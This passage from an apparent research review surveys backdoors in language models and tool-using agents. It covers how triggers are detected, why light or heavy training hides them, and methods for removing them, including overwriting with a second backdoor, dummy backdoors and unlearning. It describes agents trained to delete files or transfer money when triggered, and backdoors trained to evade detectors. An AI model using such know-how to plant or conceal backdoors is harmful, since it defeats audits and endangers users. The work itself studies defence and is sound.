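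According to Khilar, the method works least well on common tokens, so it should detect unusual trigger words more easily. But the evidence comes from models with fewer than half a billion parameters, one artificial task, and triggers that appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The auditor also needs the original model and several clean fine-tunes of it. When Khilar trained two backdoors with a penalty on the detection score, the method missed both, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

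### How strongly the model learned the trigger

The amount of training can affect how easily a backdoor is detected as much as the choice of trigger does. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in RoBERTa, an older model, while training it to classify film reviews or detect hate speech. They used a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure as triggers, and tested three detectors on each. The rare word was relatively easy to detect. Both unusually light and unusually heavy training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector.

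Light and heavy training hid the backdoor for different reasons. Two of the detectors search for text that produces the attacker's label by following the slope of the loss downwards. In the case Yan and colleagues examined, light training left a slope that led to the trigger, but the loss there was still about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector would probably not identify it as a trigger. Heavy training made the loss low at the exact trigger but almost flat around it, so the search had no direction to follow. The third detector was trained to detect backdoors from statistics of the weights, and heavy training pushed those statistics outside the range it was trained on.

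Heavy training seems to make a trigger more selective, so that similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour. This reduces false activations, but it may also make the trigger harder to discover, because those similar inputs would have led a search to it.

Light training comes closest here to testing the effect of rarity in the training data. It reduced the share of poisoned examples from 3% to 0.5%, but it also used a lower learning rate, so the effect of rarity alone is unknown. The models were also classifiers with two possible answers, and searching backwards from a known answer is much harder in a model that can generate any text.

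### Which kind of sparsity exposes a trigger?

When a model has few triggers, the owner loses more each time one is discovered, and a pool of shared fingerprints has to be large to withstand collusion. There is less evidence that having few triggers makes discovery more likely. It might make discovery more likely with Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which depends on the same string recurring in the leaked text. A model with thousands of fingerprints, each with its own key, would have no such recurring string, but the scanner's tests did not include a model like that.

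Unusual wording makes a trigger easier to find for anyone who can inspect the text or compare the weights, and it gives a memorisation-based scanner a distinctive string to recover. But it hides the trigger from people who only use the model or test it with ordinary prompts. A trigger based on meaning leaves no fixed string to recover, but ordinary prompts may be close enough in meaning to activate it.

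Triggers that are rare in the training data are probably harder to discover, but the successful detectors have hardly been tested on them. Poisoned examples made up 50% of the training data in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, 12.5% in Khilar's and 10% in most of Hughes and colleagues' models, whereas 250 documents were enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model. If so few examples leave weaker traces in what the model memorises and in its weights, the reported detection rates are too high for such backdoors.

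## Is a triggered behaviour gone once it stops firing?

A defender who can't find a trigger may still try to remove the behaviour without knowing what it is. To judge whether this worked, it helps to distinguish recognising a trigger from acting on it. An attack success rate (ASR) of zero shows only that the model no longer gives the response the tester is looking for. The model may still recognise the trigger, and may respond to it differently.

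Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured recognition of a trigger separately from the harmful action that follows it. They trained Qwen3-8B agents, which use tools to handle files, email and bank payments, to respond to a hidden trigger by writing a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", and then doing something harmful, such as deleting a directory or transferring money. The trigger was a city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. Recognition is measured by how often the agent writes the phrase, and the attack success rate (ASR) by how often it takes the harmful action.

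### Installing a second backdoor over the first

The defender in these experiments knows neither the trigger nor the action of the original backdoor, A. They install a backdoor of their own, B, with a different trigger and a different action, and then train B away in the hope that A will go with it. Huang and colleagues first checked what installing B did to A:

| Outcome | What A's trigger still produces | Experiments |
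|---|---|---|
| Erased | A's action in under 5% of cases, and the recognition phrase in under half | 56 |
| Rerouted | A's action in at most 5% of cases, but the recognition phrase in at least half | 19 |
| Partly surviving | something between the other outcomes | 10 |
| Persistent | A's action in at least half of cases | 15 |

B failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments. In the remaining 100, installing B erased A 56 times.

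It isn't clear how much of this was due to B, because Huang and colleagues report no runs in which the agents received the same amount of clean training instead, and clean fine-tuning alone removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' coding agents.

The examples that taught the agent A also seemed to affect whether the backdoors survived B. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived B with an attack success rate of 54% to 77% and reinstalled them using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but B erased four of the five. However, the researchers had picked these five as the strongest survivors of their kind, so some might have disappeared on a second attempt even with the original examples.

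### When the old trigger produces the new action

When two behaviours learned one after the other had triggers of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, the first behaviour's action never survived training on the second. Sometimes the first trigger produced the second action instead. For example, an agent that first learned to delete a directory when a request was in Arabic, and then to transfer money when a request was in Japanese, might start transferring money for Arabic requests too.

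This happened at least half the time in 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. It was more common when the triggers were of the same type (6 of 10) than when they were of different types (2 of 9), but with so few cases, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. In the other rerouted cases, the agent mostly announced the trigger without carrying out either action.

Huang and colleagues suggest that triggers of the same type share a recognition phrase, and that training on B overwrites what the agent does after writing that phrase. If so, the effect may depend partly on the experiment's design, because a real attacker would have no reason to make the agent announce its trigger. Still, experiments that train triggers together could not reveal this form of collision.

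Rerouting can also make a backdoor look as if it has gone. A tester who checks only whether the agent still deletes the directory would record an attack success rate of zero, even if the trigger now made the agent transfer money. In some of the 56 cases counted as erased, the recognition phrase had disappeared but A's trigger still set off B's action, so the share of backdoors that became harmless is somewhat below 56%.

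### Training the known backdoor away

In the last step, the defender trains the agent on inputs that contain B's trigger, paired with harmless answers. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of answer. In one, the agent simply completed the user's task. In the other, it announced the trigger, declined the harmful action and then completed the task.

The first kind of training left A with an ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the second did so in 14 of 18. These figures may overstate the method's effectiveness, because a disproportionate number of the runs used original backdoors that B had already weakened. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell by about four percentage points after the first kind of training.

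After the second kind of training, the agents almost never acted on B's trigger, though they still recognised it every time in the three models where the researchers checked. This was the aim of the training, so it is unsurprising, but it confirms that a model can keep recognising a trigger after it stops acting on it.

Huang and colleagues also looked for traces of A in one agent that no longer acted on it. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activations in each layer make the model more likely to write. Words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted in some intermediate layers, which the researchers interpret as remaining awareness of the trigger. But similar words were also prominent in the original agent when it received a harmless internet address and behaved normally. The traces may therefore come from a general habit of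 checking addresses, and one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Several backdoors in one agent

An attacker can install several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues trained two to four into the same agent and then added another, B, it erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%). Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or survived only in part, and few persisted in full. Training B away in agents where some of the original backdoors had survived left the originals' attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 tests.

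They also tested a defender who happens to know one of the original triggers. Training that backdoor away brought the ASR of the others below 5% in 52 of 60 tests:

| Backdoors in the agent | Tests in which another backdoor also fell below 5% |
|---|---|
| two | 4 of 6 |
| three | 18 of 18 |
| four | 30 of 36 |

The failures occurred mostly in particular combinations. Removing a backdoor triggered by an internet address helped least. In one agent, a French-language trigger for sending money still worked every time after that removal.

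### What must be similar for removal to spread?

In all of these backdoors, the agent announced a trigger and then overrode the user's task. This similarity may be why removing one backdoor so often removed others. Two studies from June 2026 varied the triggers and responses in different ways.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Every trigger was a string of three unusual words, but each backdoor had a different response: switching to French or German, taking a positive or negative tone, writing in capitals or lower case, or giving the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the examples and left the normal continuations unchanged.

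In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, mostly survived the removal of other kinds, and removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged.

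Removing a backdoor added at one stage of training also weakened backdoors added at another. The developers of the Gaperon models had installed French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor. When they removed the lower-case backdoor from the larger model, the French and German ones weakened too.

To explain when removal spreads, they compared how much each removal changes the network's activations. Let d_k(i) be the average change in component k, an attention head or feed-forward block, after removing backdoor i. The distance between removing backdoor i and removing backdoor j, measured on inputs containing j's trigger, is:

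distance = Σ |d_k(i) − d_k(j)|, added up over all components

While the researchers removed one backdoor, another usually kept working until this distance fell below a threshold, and then its attack success rate dropped sharply. The rank correlation between the distance and the attack success rate was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

This doesn't show that similar internal changes cause removal to spread. A model that has stopped responding to j's trigger may process that trigger in much the same way whatever made the model stop, so the small distance could result from the removal. A defender also can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires its trigger.

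*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes the opposite experiment, with one response and different kinds of trigger. All the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests. The unknown trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or an unusual sentence structure. The defender installed a "dummy" backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", then trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR of the unknown backdoor was:

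| Unknown trigger | Before | After training on refusals without a trigger | After installing and removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Training on refusals without a trigger did much less, so the dummy method must do more than make the model generally cautious. Different triggers also changed the model's activations in similar directions. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

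Some of this similarity might arise because the two backdoors produce similar answers. To check, the researchers added a third way of getting the model to comply, an optimised string that did not rely on either backdoor. Even when all three methods produced nearly the same answers, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the string. Only 16 prompts met the conditions for this comparison.

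Removing the dummy backdoor weakened the unknown one much less when their responses differed. The researchers paired an unknown backdoor for harmful requests with a dummy that made the model begin its answer with "You are stupid". Both triggers were odd strings. Removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's attack success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and had no effect in Mistral.

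This seems to conflict with Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing one backdoor can also remove another with a quite different response. But the dummy's response was a fixed phrase, and in their experiments, too, removing a backdoor with that kind of response had little effect on the French backdoor. They also trained on about 84 million tokens to remove each backdoor, while the dummy method used only 200 examples.

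The shared form of their triggers may have helped too, since a model could learn to ignore any string of three odd words. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-text backdoor. Removing the positive-text backdoor still weakened the French one, so a shared form can't be necessary.

A defender would do best to choose a dummy whose response resembles the hidden backdoor's. This requires some idea of what the backdoor does, but not of what triggers it.

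### Detecting a trigger and controlling the response

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model recognises and acts on the triggers of the pretrained Gaperon backdoors. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers looked for features that were active after a trigger but not in ordinary text or translation requests. They then set the selected features to zero and checked whether the model still switched language.

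Halfway through the 8-billion-parameter model, some features in the attention and feed-forward blocks identified the French trigger perfectly, but switching off the selected features in those blocks reduced the share of French answers by at most two percentage points. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, identified the trigger about as well. Switching those off cut French answers from 82% to 3% and German answers from 92% to 0%.

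Features in the model's later layers only reflected an output language that was already determined, and switching them off did not stop the French answers.

A feature that detects a trigger may therefore be useless for removing the behaviour. The model may still need to recognise the trigger, since information missing from one block can remain in the residual stream. If detection and action are similarly separate in Huang and colleagues' agents, the words they found in the intermediate layers could come from features that no longer lead to any action. But Antoun and colleagues studied only harmless language switching and report the best results from many autoencoders, so the separation may be less clear in other backdoors.

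### Telling removal from silence

A researcher who knows the trigger can test whether the behaviour is gone by training the model back towards its original style on data without the trigger. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, this retraining restored backdoors that had been suppressed by training the model to write like a pirate.

The two-weight model illustrates the test. The selective model has weights (−4, 8), while a second model has weights (−4, 0), so the trigger has no effect on it. If a new style adds 10 to the score of a rival answer, the two models' scores with the trigger present become −6 and −14. Both ASRs are then below 0.3%, and a test on 100 inputs would probably show no difference. Undoing the style returns the first model's ASR to 98% and the second's to only 1.8%.

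How quickly a model relearns the behaviour is another sign. If the two models keep the new style but train on triggered examples with a learning rate of 1, the first passes an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% after four steps and the second after eight.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to image classifiers whose backdoors seemed to have gone. The researchers trained the classifiers for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger and the attacker's label. The backdoors soon returned. Even after two of the best removal methods, the attack success rate recovered by about 82% and 85% on average. It stayed low in classifiers that had never had a backdoor, and in those whose backdoor the researchers had removed using the real trigger with correct labels. Without the comparison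 with clean classifiers, fast relearning might only mean that the backdoor is easy to learn.

The three studies of removal that spreads between backdoors do not report a test of this kind, so their low success rates could reflect suppression rather than removal. A fair test of the dummy method would also need a different comparison model, one that never had the unknown backdoor but had learned and unlearned the dummy, because learning one trigger might make the next easier to learn even if nothing of the original backdoor remains.

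A backdoor can become active again after removal even if the model's weights don't change. Min and colleagues also trained a small network to make slight changes to images, and these changes reactivated backdoors in the cleaned classifiers. Nobody has shown whether a similar method would work on the language models described here.

The weights can provide further evidence. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes from backdoored and clean fine-tuning in models that describe images and answer questions about them. Most of the main directions of change were similar, but a few in the backdoored models were almost at right angles to the clean ones. Removing those few directions brought the ASR close to zero.

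Yang and colleagues then measured how much of the change along these directions, measured by its squared size, remained after different defences. Four existing defences left at least 93%, while the team's own method left at most 17%. A large remainder is a good reason to run the retraining tests before calling a backdoor removed, though it doesn't prove that the backdoor can return, since changes elsewhere in the network may block it permanently.
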